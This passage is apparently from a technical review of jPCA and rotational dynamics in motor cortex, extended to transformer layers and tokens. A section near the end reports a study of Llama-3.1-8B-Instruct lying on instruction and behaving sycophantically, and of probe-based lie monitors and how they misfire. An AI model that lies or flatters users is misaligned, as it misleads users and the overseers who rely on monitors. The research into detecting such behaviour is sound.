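jPCA is a method for finding rotations in the activity of a neural population. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, introduced it to study the motor cortex, which helps to control voluntary movement. In dPCA, time is only another label on the data. Researchers use jPCA to test whether the population state at one moment predicts where the state will go next, much as the position and velocity of a pendulum predict its swing. Churchland and colleagues found strong rotations in monkeys making single reaches, and argued that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system, meaning that its present state largely determines its next one. Other researchers have since produced similar rotations in systems that work quite differently. Their disagreement bears on language models too, because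 researchers have also reported rotations in transformers.

### How jPCA finds a rotation

The method starts from the usual array of trial-averaged firing rates, which the researcher rescales so that the most active neurons don't dominate. The researcher then subtracts, at each moment, each neuron's mean across all conditions. This removes the shared activity that dPCA puts in a component of its own, leaving only the differences between conditions. PCA then reduces these differences to six components, so the state x at each moment in each condition is a list of six numbers. Keeping only six lowers the risk of finding a faint, accidental rotation among hundreds of dimensions.

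The researcher then compares each state with its rate of change, estimated from samples 10 milliseconds apart, and fits the equation

dx/dt = Mx

with a single matrix M for all moments and conditions. In an ordinary regression, all 36 entries of M could take any value. jPCA requires M to be skew-symmetric, which means that its diagonal is zero and every other entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. That leaves 15 free numbers.

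Two signals are enough to show why such a matrix produces rotation. Suppose that

x₁ = cos ωt and x₂ = sin ωt

where ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. The second signal trails the first by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Their rates of change are

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

so M has the rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0), and is skew-symmetric. If ω is 2, a state at (1, 0) has the velocity (0, 2), and a state at (0, 1) has the velocity (−2, 0). The velocity is always at right angles to the line from the origin to the state, so the state moves in a circle. If both signals were sin ωt instead, each would still oscillate, but the state would only move back and forth along a diagonal line.

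The same holds in six dimensions. For any skew-symmetric M, xᵀMx = 0, so the state never moves towards the origin or away from it. The eigenvalues of M come in imaginary pairs, ±iω, and each pair belongs to a plane in which the state turns at speed ω. Six dimensions give three such planes, and jPCA plots the one with the largest ω. In that plane, the starting state affects only the size of the circle and where on it the state begins, so the model predicts that all conditions will rotate in the same direction and at the same speed.

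jPCA returns a plane for any data, so researchers also need to measure how well the rotation fits. Churchland and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in dx/dt that the equation predicts, for both the skew-symmetric matrix and the best unconstrained one. If the two values are close, rotation accounts for most of what a linear rule can predict. Both values can still be low, in which case a linear rule misses most of the motion.

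### Rotations during reaching

Churchland and colleagues analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, plus 364 recordings from electrode arrays implanted in two of them. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for the target, sometimes around barriers. Each of the nine data sets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. The analysis focused on the 200 milliseconds in which activity changes from preparing the movement to producing it.

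In each data set, the population state rotated in the same direction for all reaches, including those to opposite sides and those that curved clockwise or anticlockwise. The state at the end of preparation largely determined where each rotation began and how large it was. The main plane captured 28 percent of the variance on average, nearly as much as the second and third principal components together (29 percent). Most data sets had two or three planes with rotations at different speeds, and these planes together captured 50 to 70 percent of the variance.

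These percentages describe the differences between reaches, because the researchers had already subtracted the activity that the reaches shared. That shared activity can be large. In *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp*, Rouse and Schieber (2018) varied both the location and the object in a reach-to-grasp task, and found that activity related to either was only a third the size of the activity common to the whole task. The dimensions carrying information about location and object also shifted during the trial, whereas jPCA looks for planes that stay fixed.

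Churchland and colleagues tested whether ordinary tuning could explain the rotations by simulating neurons that responded to the velocity and speed of the hand. A second simulation used position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration. They also recorded electrical activity from the monkeys' muscles. None of these populations rotated consistently. In both simulations, the skew-symmetric matrix fitted much worse than the unconstrained one, whereas for the recorded neurons it fitted almost as well. The muscles' activity also rose and fell several times during a reach, but it lacked pairs of patterns that stayed about 90 degrees apart.

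Reaching is not rhythmic, so it is not obvious why the cortex would use rotations. Churchland and colleagues proposed that it builds muscle commands by adding rotations together. They modelled the activity of a shoulder muscle as the sum of two brief oscillations, whose frequencies stayed the same for every reach while their sizes and timing varied. The model's output had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the recorded activity, but this close fit is less impressive because the model had five adjustable values for each reach (two sizes, two phases and an offset). A better test was the model's prediction that faster reaches would involve larger rotations, not faster ones. In the two monkeys trained to reach at different speeds, rotations were larger and slightly slower for fast reaches than for slow ones (8.8 versus 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 versus 13.5 in the other).

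Churchland and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex is probably "an engine of movement" whose neurons appear to represent movement parameters only incidentally. In their account, preparation sets the starting state and the system's dynamics produce the activity that follows. They were more cautious about where those dynamics arise, which could be within the cortex or in loops through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. They argued that sensory feedback from the moving arm could not explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of the activity, because the hand had not yet moved.

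### Neurons that fire in a fixed order

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, offered a simpler explanation. They took one of the 2012 data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked. Activity passed through the sorted neurons like a wave, and the order mostly held for individual kinds of reach. Such a sequence bends the trajectory because the state turns away from the early neurons' axes as their activity falls and towards the late neurons' axes as their activity rises.

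Lebedev and colleagues then simulated 218 neurons that were not tuned to movement or connected to each other. Each neuron produced a single burst slightly later than the neuron before it, with a random height in each condition. At first jPCA returned noise, which they attributed to the subtraction of the mean across conditions. When they started the wave 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles. It also returned circles if they left out the subtraction, but not if all the neurons peaked at the same time.

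The simulation shows that jPCA can find rotations where no circuit generates them. It is weaker evidence about the monkey data, because Churchland and colleagues had aligned their trials precisely on the start of the movement, and a shift of 150 milliseconds is large compared with their 200-millisecond window. They had also subtracted the mean across conditions, because a rotation common to all conditions might have a trivial cause.

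Lebedev and colleagues considered that subtraction unjustified, since the equation is supposed to describe firing rates and not deviations from an average. For a linear system, however, there is a good reason for it. Suppose that every condition c follows the same rule and receives the same outside input u(t):

dx_c/dt = Mx_c + u(t)

Averaging over conditions gives the same equation for the mean state x̄. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the input:

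d(x_c − x̄)/dt = M(x_c − x̄)

The deviations therefore follow the original rule without the input. This doesn't hold if the system is nonlinear or the input differs between conditions, so the objection still partly applies to a real brain.

In another demonstration, Lebedev and colleagues used regression to turn the monkeys' recordings into a figure eight, and the result generalised to kinds of reach they had left out of the fit. Nobody would conclude from this that the motor cortex computes figure eights. But they gave the regression the desired curve as its target, whereas jPCA has only 15 free parameters and works on six components that PCA selected for their variance.

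Neurons that represent movement, as the older view holds, can also produce rotations if they fire in sequence. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated 200 neurons tuned to hand velocity, as Churchland and colleagues had done, but gave each neuron its own delay. The delays had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, close to what earlier recordings had found. The simulated activity did rotate, with 16 percent of the variance in the first plane, and the R² of the skew-symmetric fit was 79 percent of that of the unconstrained fit. The 2012 tuning models therefore failed to produce rotations partly because they lacked delays.

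### Null data with the same correlations

Since delays alone can produce rotations, a test needs a null model that keeps the delays and removes the structure in dispute. Michaels and colleagues built one by shuffling each neuron's responses among the reaches. For example, one neuron's response to a leftward reach might replace its response to an upward reach, while another neuron's responses were shuffled differently. Each neuron kept its own responses and therefore its timing. The researchers accepted only shuffles that left the covariance between neurons at least 95 percent similar to the original.

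Reassigning the velocity-tuned neurons' responses left their rotations about as strong as before (p = 0.71), so the rotations did not depend on which responses belonged to the same reach. Reassignment weakened the rotations in a simulated dynamical system (p < 0.001) and in recordings from the motor cortex. Michaels and colleagues concluded that tuning with delays does not explain the monkeys' data, though they warned against applying the test to small numbers of neurons or conditions. Lebedev and colleagues replied that some of the reassigned data may have been unsuitable for jPCA, as their own simulated wave was at first, in which case a loss of rotations would be uninformative.

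Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, one of the designers of jPCA, developed a more general test in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). They generated data that matched the recordings' covariances across neurons, times and conditions but were otherwise as random as possible. Such data keep familiar properties of neurons, such as smooth changes over time, broad tuning and patterns of activity that many neurons share. If the random data rotate as strongly as the recordings, the covariances are enough to explain the rotation.

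The rotations in motor cortex passed this test. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) acknowledge in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* that the test confirmed the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features, although Lebedev is a leading critic of the dynamical interpretation. However, the random data do not preserve which neuron peaks at which time. A sequence running from early to late neurons has the same separate covariances as one running in reverse, so the random data are no more likely to contain one than the other. A consistent firing order could therefore pass the test as well.

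The null data also show how much rotation to expect from simple features. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) applied the test to an artificial network that controlled a simulated arm. The rotational fit had an R² of 0.55, compared with a median of 0.27 for null data matched to the network. Without this comparison, a researcher might have attributed the whole fit to the network's dynamics.

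An analysis that doesn't depend on finding rotations also supports the dynamical view. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* tests whether activity across neurons, times and conditions can be reconstructed more simply from a few basic neurons or a few basic conditions. If neurons respond to a few outside signals, each neuron's activity is a mixture of those signals, so a few basic neurons suffice. In a linear dynamical system, each condition's activity follows from its starting state, and mixing two starting states mixes the later activity in the same way, so a few basic conditions suffice. All the recordings from the primary visual cortex were simplest in terms of neurons, and all those from the motor cortex were simplest in terms of conditions. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only dynamical ones reproduced its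 pattern.

Kuzmina and colleagues clarified part of the dispute by separating the rotation of a single condition from the tendency of many conditions to rotate together. They showed mathematically that a travelling wave, meaning activity that passes through the neurons in order, is enough to make a single condition rotate. Whether many conditions rotate together depends mostly on how variation within conditions relates to variation between them. A wave model was a good fit for all 59 recordings they examined, including some made during grasping in which the original researchers had found no rotation. Waves are therefore too common to explain by themselves why conditions rotate together in some recordings and not others.

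### Feedback instead of an internal engine

Even a rotation that passes every statistical test could have several causes. Suppose that connections within an area change its state by Ax, and that feedback from outside the area adds Kx. The total is

dx/dt = Ax + Kx = (A + K)x

and jPCA can estimate only the sum of A and K. The same rotation could come from the area's own connections, from the feedback, or from both. Feedback in an animal arrives after a delay, which makes the equation approximate but does not help to separate the two.

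Kalidindi and colleagues tested this possibility by training networks to move a simulated arm with six muscles. The networks received information about the arm's joints and muscles after a delay of 50 milliseconds. In some networks, the researchers fixed the recurrent connections, which link units within a layer, at zero throughout training, so activity could change only in response to changing input. These networks still learned to reach, and their activity rotated with an R² of 0.46, compared with 0.70 for a network with recurrent connections. The result without recurrent connections was also significant against Elsayed and Cunningham's null data (p = 0.01).

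The researchers found similar rotations when the task was to hold the arm still against an unexpected push. They recorded from monkeys performing the same task, both in the motor cortex and in somatosensory and parietal areas, which process touch and body position.

| Signal during the push | R², rotation only | R², any linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.83 |
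| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Monkeys' somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Monkeys' joint angles and velocities | 0.38 to 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Monkeys' muscles | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

When a limb swings out and back, its position and velocity are about a quarter of a cycle apart, so plotting one against the other traces a rotation. Sensory areas that follow the arm could show the same pattern and pass it to the motor cortex. When Kalidindi and colleagues trained a network to track a target moving at constant speed, so that the arm no longer had to stop, the rotational R² fell to 0.13. That value was still significantly higher than in the matched null data, so a significant result does not imply a strong rotation.

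Churchland and colleagues' point about timing is still a good reply for the beginning of a reach, when there is no movement to sense yet. But the motor system also has internal feedback, including copies of its own commands, which can arrive before the arm moves. Kalidindi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an animal's motor cortex needed input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to carry out a movement. They conclude that the rotations may reflect the dynamics of the whole motor system, though they do not deny that connections within the motor cortex contribute.

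### Grasping and other brain areas

In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) found that rotations were weak or absent when monkeys grasped objects. If rotations were the general mechanism by which the motor cortex produces movement, they should appear during grasping too. A robotic arm brought objects to the monkeys, which kept their own arms still and shaped their hands to grasp. The researchers compared activity before contact with recordings from other monkeys that were reaching. An unconstrained linear rule with ten components also predicted activity much less well during grasping than during reaching.

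Suresh and colleagues also measured "tangling", which is high when the population passes through similar states but moves on from them in different directions. A system driven by its own state should have little tangling, because the same state should always lead to the same next step. During reaching, activity in motor cortex was much less tangled than the arm's movement. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the hand's movement, and about as tangled as activity in somatosensory cortex.

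These results count against the idea that a single mechanism generates all movements, but they have several possible explanations. Grasping may involve more input from other areas, or its dynamics may have too many dimensions to detect in samples of 58 and 53 neurons. Suresh and colleagues also used the somatosensory cortex as an example of an area driven mainly by input, but Kalidindi and colleagues later found clear rotations there. Rotations therefore seem a poor guide to whether an area generates its own activity.

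Many researchers now measure the rotations without taking a position on their cause. *Methylphenidate modulates motor cortical dynamics and behavior* uses them to study a drug's effects, because they are a large signal that starts just before a movement and lasts until it ends. The paper describes their relationship to sensory feedback as a subject of ongoing work. The question of cause also arises for artificial networks. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* finds strong rotations in a network trained on a decision task and interprets them as a by-product of units becoming active in sequence.

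Claims about the function of rotations have been harder to test, partly because researchers have no agreed definition of a rotation and often judge by eye. Kuzmina and colleagues give the example of the supplementary motor area, which helps organise sequences of actions. Its activity did not rotate when monkeys reached, but it followed a helix when they pedalled with their hands and rotated when they estimated time intervals. One group proposed that the activity did not rotate during reaching because the area keeps track of context. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, other researchers used the same interpretation to explain why rotations were present in a human speech area.

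## Treating a transformer's layers or tokens as time

jPCA needs a time axis, and a transformer offers two substitutes: the order of its layers and the order of its tokens. Researchers have tried both and reported rotations, attractors and changes of regime like those in the brain. But neither order meets all the usual assumptions about neural dynamics, and some of the reported patterns are no stronger than those in a random walk or a random matrix.

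### What each order changes

If layers are the time steps, the residual stream at one token follows

h_(k+1) = h_k + f_k(h_k)

where h_k is the vector entering layer k and f_k is what that layer adds. This resembles the simplest way of simulating a differential equation on a computer, in which each new state is the old state plus a small change. However, f has a subscript because every layer has its own weights. jPCA fits a single matrix to all moments, which is reasonable for a brain area whose connections hardly change during a 200-millisecond reach. In a 32-layer transformer, the rule changes at every step.

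The equation also leaves out the other tokens. Because attention draws on them, the vectors at all positions are needed to determine any one token's vector at the next layer. Most studies of depth nevertheless follow a single token, usually the last one.

If tokens are the time steps, the weights are the same at every step, but the state at one token no longer produces the state at the next. The vector entering layer 10 at the fifth token depends on the vectors entering layer 9 at tokens one to five, not on the vector entering layer 10 at the fourth token. Attention can also retrieve a detail directly from 500 tokens ago, whereas a neural circuit has to maintain the detail in its activity or its connections.

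| Assumption about neural dynamics | Layers as time | Tokens as time |
|---|---|---|
| One rule applies at every step | No, each layer has its own weights | Yes, the weights stay the same |
| The present state determines the next, apart from outside input | Only if the state includes every token | No, attention rereads earlier tokens |
| The system can run long enough to settle | No, it stops after the last layer | Up to the limit on text length |

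A recurrent network fits these assumptions much better because it carries one state forward and repeatedly applies the same rule to it. Methods that make weaker assumptions about time, such as dPCA, can be applied to layers or tokens without requiring a rule that links them.

### Rotations in single units

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated depth as time in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 1,000 passages through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token, before each attention step and each feed-forward step. This gave 64 time points for each of 4,096 units.

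Most units' values correlated above 0.8 from one time point to the next, even in the earliest layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising because the residual stream has no privileged basis. But each step adds to the existing vector, so some continuity is inevitable in any basis. If an update is uncorrelated with a unit's current value and has three quarters of its standard deviation, the correlation between the old and new values is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8.

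To look for rotations, the researchers plotted each unit's activation on the horizontal axis and its rate of change across layers on the vertical axis. They followed the points in order and added up the changes in direction. Each unit's path made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They likened the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that a system would repeat if nothing disturbed it.

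However, almost any fluctuating quantity, such as a city's daily temperature, will circle clockwise in such a plot. The point is above the horizontal axis and moves right while the slope is positive, then drops below the axis and moves left while the slope is negative. The plots also compare each unit only with itself, whereas jPCA is used to find a rotation that many neurons and conditions share.

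Shuffling does not test for this effect. The result of about zero suggests that the shuffle moved each activation together with its original slope, which breaks the link between the slope and the next movement. Under such a shuffle, every order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing it turns clockwise motion into anticlockwise motion, so the average is zero for any data. If the researchers had recalculated the slopes after shuffling, even the shuffled points would have circled.

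A random walk, which adds an independent random number at each step, is a fairer comparison. For this report, we applied Fernando and Guitchounts' formula to such a walk, taking the slope at each point as half the difference between its two neighbours. The walk turns by an average of 0.177 of a full circle per step. Sixty-four points give 62 changes of direction, or about 11 rotations, slightly more than in the model.

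The units may still be doing something orderly, but the number of rotations isn't evidence of that. Smoother walks turn less often, so a good null model would match the smoothness of each unit, much as the null data in the motor-cortex dispute matched the recordings' correlations. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) comes closer to this by comparing the paths of 100 words through the layers of several models with paths made from random directions. The models' paths were longer than the random ones relative to the distance between their ends. If the random paths had steps of similar length, this means that later updates partly undo earlier ones. That is a real difference from a random walk, but it is not a rotation.

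Fernando and Guitchounts also looked for attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a disturbance. They laid a grid of points over the plane defined by the first two principal components of the residual stream, and replaced the model's activations at a chosen layer with the vector for each point. The activity moved back towards its normal path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after replacements at layer 0 or layer 31. The paper's summary places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, although its results describe the best recovery in the middle layers.

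The partial recovery has several possible explanations. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the components from all layers and passages together, so the first two probably capture the growth in activity that all texts share, like the timing signal that dominates recordings from the cortex. The activations could return to that shared path without the model restoring the content of the text. Attention could also have copied information back from earlier tokens if those tokens kept their normal activations. The researchers acknowledge that such large replacements may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

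### Jacobians and their eigenvalues

A later study measured how whole layers respond to small disturbances. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer they computed the Jacobian,

J_k = ∂h_(k+1)/∂h_k

which is a square matrix with one row and one column per unit. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i after the layer for a small change in unit j before it. A small disturbance d therefore leaves the layer as J_k d.

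The eigenvalues of a layer's Jacobian show whether the layer rotates disturbances. Suppose a layer with two units has a Jacobian with rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). The layer changes the disturbance (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), which is about 12 percent longer and points 27 degrees away from the original. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.5i, and a complex pair like this corresponds to a plane in which the layer rotates disturbances. Along a direction with a real eigenvalue, the layer only stretches, shrinks or flips disturbances.

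Fernando and Guitchounts averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 passages and found that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues were complex in every model and at every layer. They concluded that trained transformers send information through rotating modes at every depth.

But almost all the eigenvalues of a large random matrix are complex too. *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) recounts a proof by Edelman, Kostlan and Shub that a real n × n matrix with independent Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. For n = 4,096, the size of the Llama and OLMo Jacobians, that formula gives 51 real eigenvalues, so 98.8 percent are complex. For Gemma's 2,560 units, the figure is 98.4 percent.

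This result doesn't depend much on the type of random matrix. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same leading formula for matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1. *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (Simm, 2017) shows that multiplying m Gaussian matrices raises the expected number of real eigenvalues to about √(2nm/π). For two matrices of size 4,096, that gives 72 real eigenvalues, so 98.2 percent are complex. The skip connection, which passes a layer's input through unchanged, adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian. This shifts every eigenvalue by 1, which doesn't change whether it is real or complex.

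The percentage of complex eigenvalues is also a poor measure of how much a layer rotates its input. Fernando and Guitchounts counted an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeded one millionth, which for an eigenvalue near 1 is a rotation of about 0.00006 degrees. They reported the same 98 percent for late layers, even though they described those layers as nearly symmetric and a perfectly symmetric matrix has no complex eigenvalues. They gave no separate percentage for an untrained network.

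### Comparisons with an untrained network

Other findings in the same study have better support because OLMo's developers also released the untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. If a pattern appears in both the trained and untrained networks, the design is enough to explain it, and if it appears only after training, the model learned it.

One such finding concerns how many directions of disturbance reach the end of the model. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives a matrix that describes the effect of a small change at the bottom on the activity at the top. Its singular values σ_i are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. The effective rank is

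exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j²

The effective rank is ten if ten directions share the output equally and the rest contribute nothing. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after 1.41 million training steps. This is roughly an eightfold fall, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The true fall may be larger, because the researchers kept only 512 directions when they multiplied the matrices, which capped the value for the untrained network. Llama and Gemma had effective ranks of 6.7 and 5.9, but there were no untrained versions to compare them with.

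A matrix can have a low effective rank without eliminating any direction. For example, a matrix that stretches one of 100 directions tenfold and leaves the other 99 unchanged has an effective rank of about 20.

To test what causes the narrowing, the researchers split each Jacobian into a part that determines its eigenvalues and a remainder, then removed the remainder. In Llama, this raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. When they instead replaced the remainder with random numbers of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216. The narrowing therefore depends heavily on how training arranges the remainder, and counting eigenvalues cannot reveal that arrangement.

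Training also changed how closely a layer's input directions match its output directions. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions to which a layer is most sensitive with the 64 output directions in which it responds most strongly. Their overlap measure is 1 if the two sets match and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In OLMo's middle layers, the overlap fell from 0.95 to 0.65 during training. In trained Llama, it was about 0.04 at layer 2 and 0.70 at layer 29.

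The researchers describe this as a progression from rotation to symmetry, but low overlap does not require rotation. A layer whose matrix has rows (1, 5) and (0, 1) reads mostly from the second unit and writes mostly to the first, but its eigenvalues are both real, so it does not rotate. The high overlap in late layers seems to come from the skip connection. When the researchers subtracted the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, from Llama's Jacobians, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer.

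The researchers also grouped units whose activity was correlated, and these groups accounted for more of the Jacobians' structure than random groups of the same size. This was true in all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo, so it is not evidence of a learned division of labour. Units that linked several groups differed from other units in how strongly the layers amplified them, and this difference emerged with training. It was significant in none of the layers at the start and in 24 at the end.

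Randomising part of a model is a weaker version of the same check. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports that paths through the layers of three small models bent more for reasoning prompts (0.71 to 0.83 radians per step) than for variations in wording (0.27 to 0.31). Randomising the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, reduced the differences between prompt types to below 0.05 radians. The effect therefore depends on something the model learned, but this control alone does not show that the layers process reasoning in a special way.

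Fernando and Guitchounts computed all their Jacobians by taking the last token's activation from a full passage and putting it through a copy of the layer with no other tokens present. The layer can then attend only to that token, whatever its activation is, so the Jacobians miss how a disturbance would change what the model attends to, as well as every effect that passes through other tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the narrowing limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output. Their measurements don't support such a general limit, because they cover only small disturbances to a token in isolation.

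### Trajectories across tokens

Studies that use tokens as time have mostly examined the shape of the path. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took from vision research the idea that if successive population states lie on a straight line, a system can predict the next state by repeating the last step. They measured curvature as the angle between successive steps, x_(t+1) − x_t, at a given layer. In trained models, curvature fell from the first layers to the middle ones.

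If the vectors at successive tokens were unrelated, the angle between successive steps would average about 120 degrees, because each step would partly reverse the one before. Independent steps would give 90 degrees, and a straight line would give zero. A fall in curvature in the middle layers may therefore mean only that neighbouring tokens' vectors are more alike there, not that the model extrapolates from one token to the next.

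*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) repeats the finding in a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, with 600 text sequences. Straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 and was weaker for random text, so it depends on the structure of language. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) describes a brief straightening at the ends of sentences, along both tokens and layers.

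A straight path does not show that the model uses the path. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that the recent path of a model's activations helped predict how much effort people need to read a word. But at the layer used for these predictions, the direction of one step barely predicted the direction of the next. The paper concludes that the model computes each word more or less from scratch, and that the local continuity comes from the human writing in its training data.

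The statistics of activations across tokens also change over the course of a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) compared activations from two language models with surrogate data whose statistics did not depend on position. The number of dimensions the activations occupied grew with each token in the models but stayed nearly constant in the surrogate data. The correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart also varied with position. A single fixed rule for how activations change from token to token, like the one jPCA assumes, is therefore unlikely to fit a whole passage.

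Up to about 80 percent of the variance at one token lay in directions already used by the preceding tokens (up to 100). Lubana and colleagues argue that this is a problem for SAEs, whose training treats each token as independent of the ones before it. They built an alternative that splits each activation into a part predicted from the context and a new part, and trained it on Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed the activations about as well as standard SAEs. The similarity between its predictable part and the slowly changing half of the activity was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the SAEs.

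In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events, while the SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word. The predictable part made up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction by size but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance on its own. It seems to describe a slowly changing background, and most of the change from one token to the next is in the new part. The method is therefore more useful for following topics and events than for predicting a model's next state.

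### Dynamical regimes during generation

Measures from brain recordings can also reflect the text a model writes rather than the model's computation. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) applied two such measures to GPT-2-medium, a small, old model, while it generated 256 tokens at a time. One measures how long fluctuations persist. The other, metastability, measures how much the channels move in and out of step with one another. In people, measures like these help distinguish wakefulness from deep sleep and anaesthesia.

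Their combined score was higher for prompts for structured reasoning than for prompts to repeat a phrase. It was also higher than when the researchers made the model's word choice very random, removed attention heads or added noise to the weights. But repetitive, random and coherent texts vary differently from token to token, and activations depend on the text. Computing the score from the tokens' input vectors alone, or from an untrained network given the same text, would show how much of the difference comes from the model's processing.

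The experiments on damaged models illustrate the problem. Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Activity flows upwards through a transformer, so damage near the top can affect the lower layers only by changing the tokens that the model generates and then takes as input. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that they measured indirect effects. They also took the ideal value for persistence from recordings of awake people, and nobody has shown that the same value is ideal for a transformer.

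### Rotation under prompts to lie

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to safety, which is how a model's representation of truth changes across layers when it is told to lie. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at every layer. The directions for the two instructions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to separate at around layer 9, and were nearly opposite by the late layers.

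"Rotation" here means a growing angle between two directions, not a state that circles. The researchers measured it as the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The measure is 0 for no rotation and 2 for a complete reversal. Noise alone can produce a high value because the measure takes the largest drop, so the researchers shuffled the "true" and "false" labels 10,000 times to see what values to expect by chance.

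| Task | Average rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Describing a scene from another person's position | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false opinion | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination, or giving wrong answers without being told to | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The main text reports rotation for both lying and sycophancy, but the test does not support the sycophancy result, since shuffled labels gave at least as large a value about 63 percent of the time. Hallucination was meant to be a control without rotation, yet its value was higher than chance. Yang and colleagues argue that cosine similarity means less for hallucination because the model does not separate true from false statements along a clear direction.

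The result for lying is solid, but the direction for truth need not have turned. Suppose that late layers represent both whether a statement is true and which answer the model is about to give. Let t be the shift in activity due to truth, and a the shift due to answering "True" instead of "False". In the honest condition, true statements lead to the answer "True", so the difference of means is t + a. In the lying condition they lead to "False", so it is t − a. If t and a are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

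(|t|² − |a|²)/(|t|² + |a|²)

This value is 1 before the model has prepared an answer, 0 when the two shifts are equally large, and −0.8 when a is three times as long as t. The whole reversal can happen while t stays fixed. In that case, a monitor that read truth along a direction unaffected by a would keep working, but one that used the difference of means from honest prompts would give the wrong answer in late layers.

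Yang and colleagues mostly analysed trials in which the model followed its instruction, so truth and instruction together determined the answer, as with the hidden second square in the monkeys' location task. Including failed lies would help to separate truth from the answer. The rotation was weaker when the model failed to lie (1.03, from only six versions of the prompt) than when it succeeded (1.45). Having the model reply with a letter whose meaning changes from prompt to prompt would separate truth from the word the model is about to write.

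Yang and colleagues used activation patching to link the rotation to behaviour. They took average activations from the lying runs and inserted them into honest runs, one attention head at a time. A few heads in the middle layers had a large effect on the answer. Patching those heads together changed the answer and produced the rotation, while patching random heads did almost nothing. They conclude only that the rotation and the behaviour have a common cause, since the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

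They also followed individual prompts through the layers. A classifier that used each prompt's path along three directions distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90 percent accuracy, where chance is 33 percent. Accuracy fell to 77 percent on instructions that were not in its training data. It fell to 68 percent when they trained the classifier on explicit instructions to lie and tested it on role-play in which the model had only an incentive to lie, such as making a sale. One of the three directions was the average difference between following an honest instruction and following an instruction to lie. Failed lies and successful lies looked similar along this direction, so a monitor based on it alone could raise an alarm even when the model had told the truth.

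## LFADS and models fitted to recorded activity

LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems) fits a recurrent neural network to recorded spikes. It can learn a nonlinear rule for how activity changes and works on single trials, whereas jPCA summarises the changes with one matrix and relies on averages over many trials. The network that LFADS fits is a surrogate model, which researchers train to reproduce recorded activity and then study in place of the original system. Interpretability researchers also build surrogates, even though they already have the original model. In both fields, a surrogate can reproduce the activity very well and still work differently from the original.

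### How LFADS models a trial

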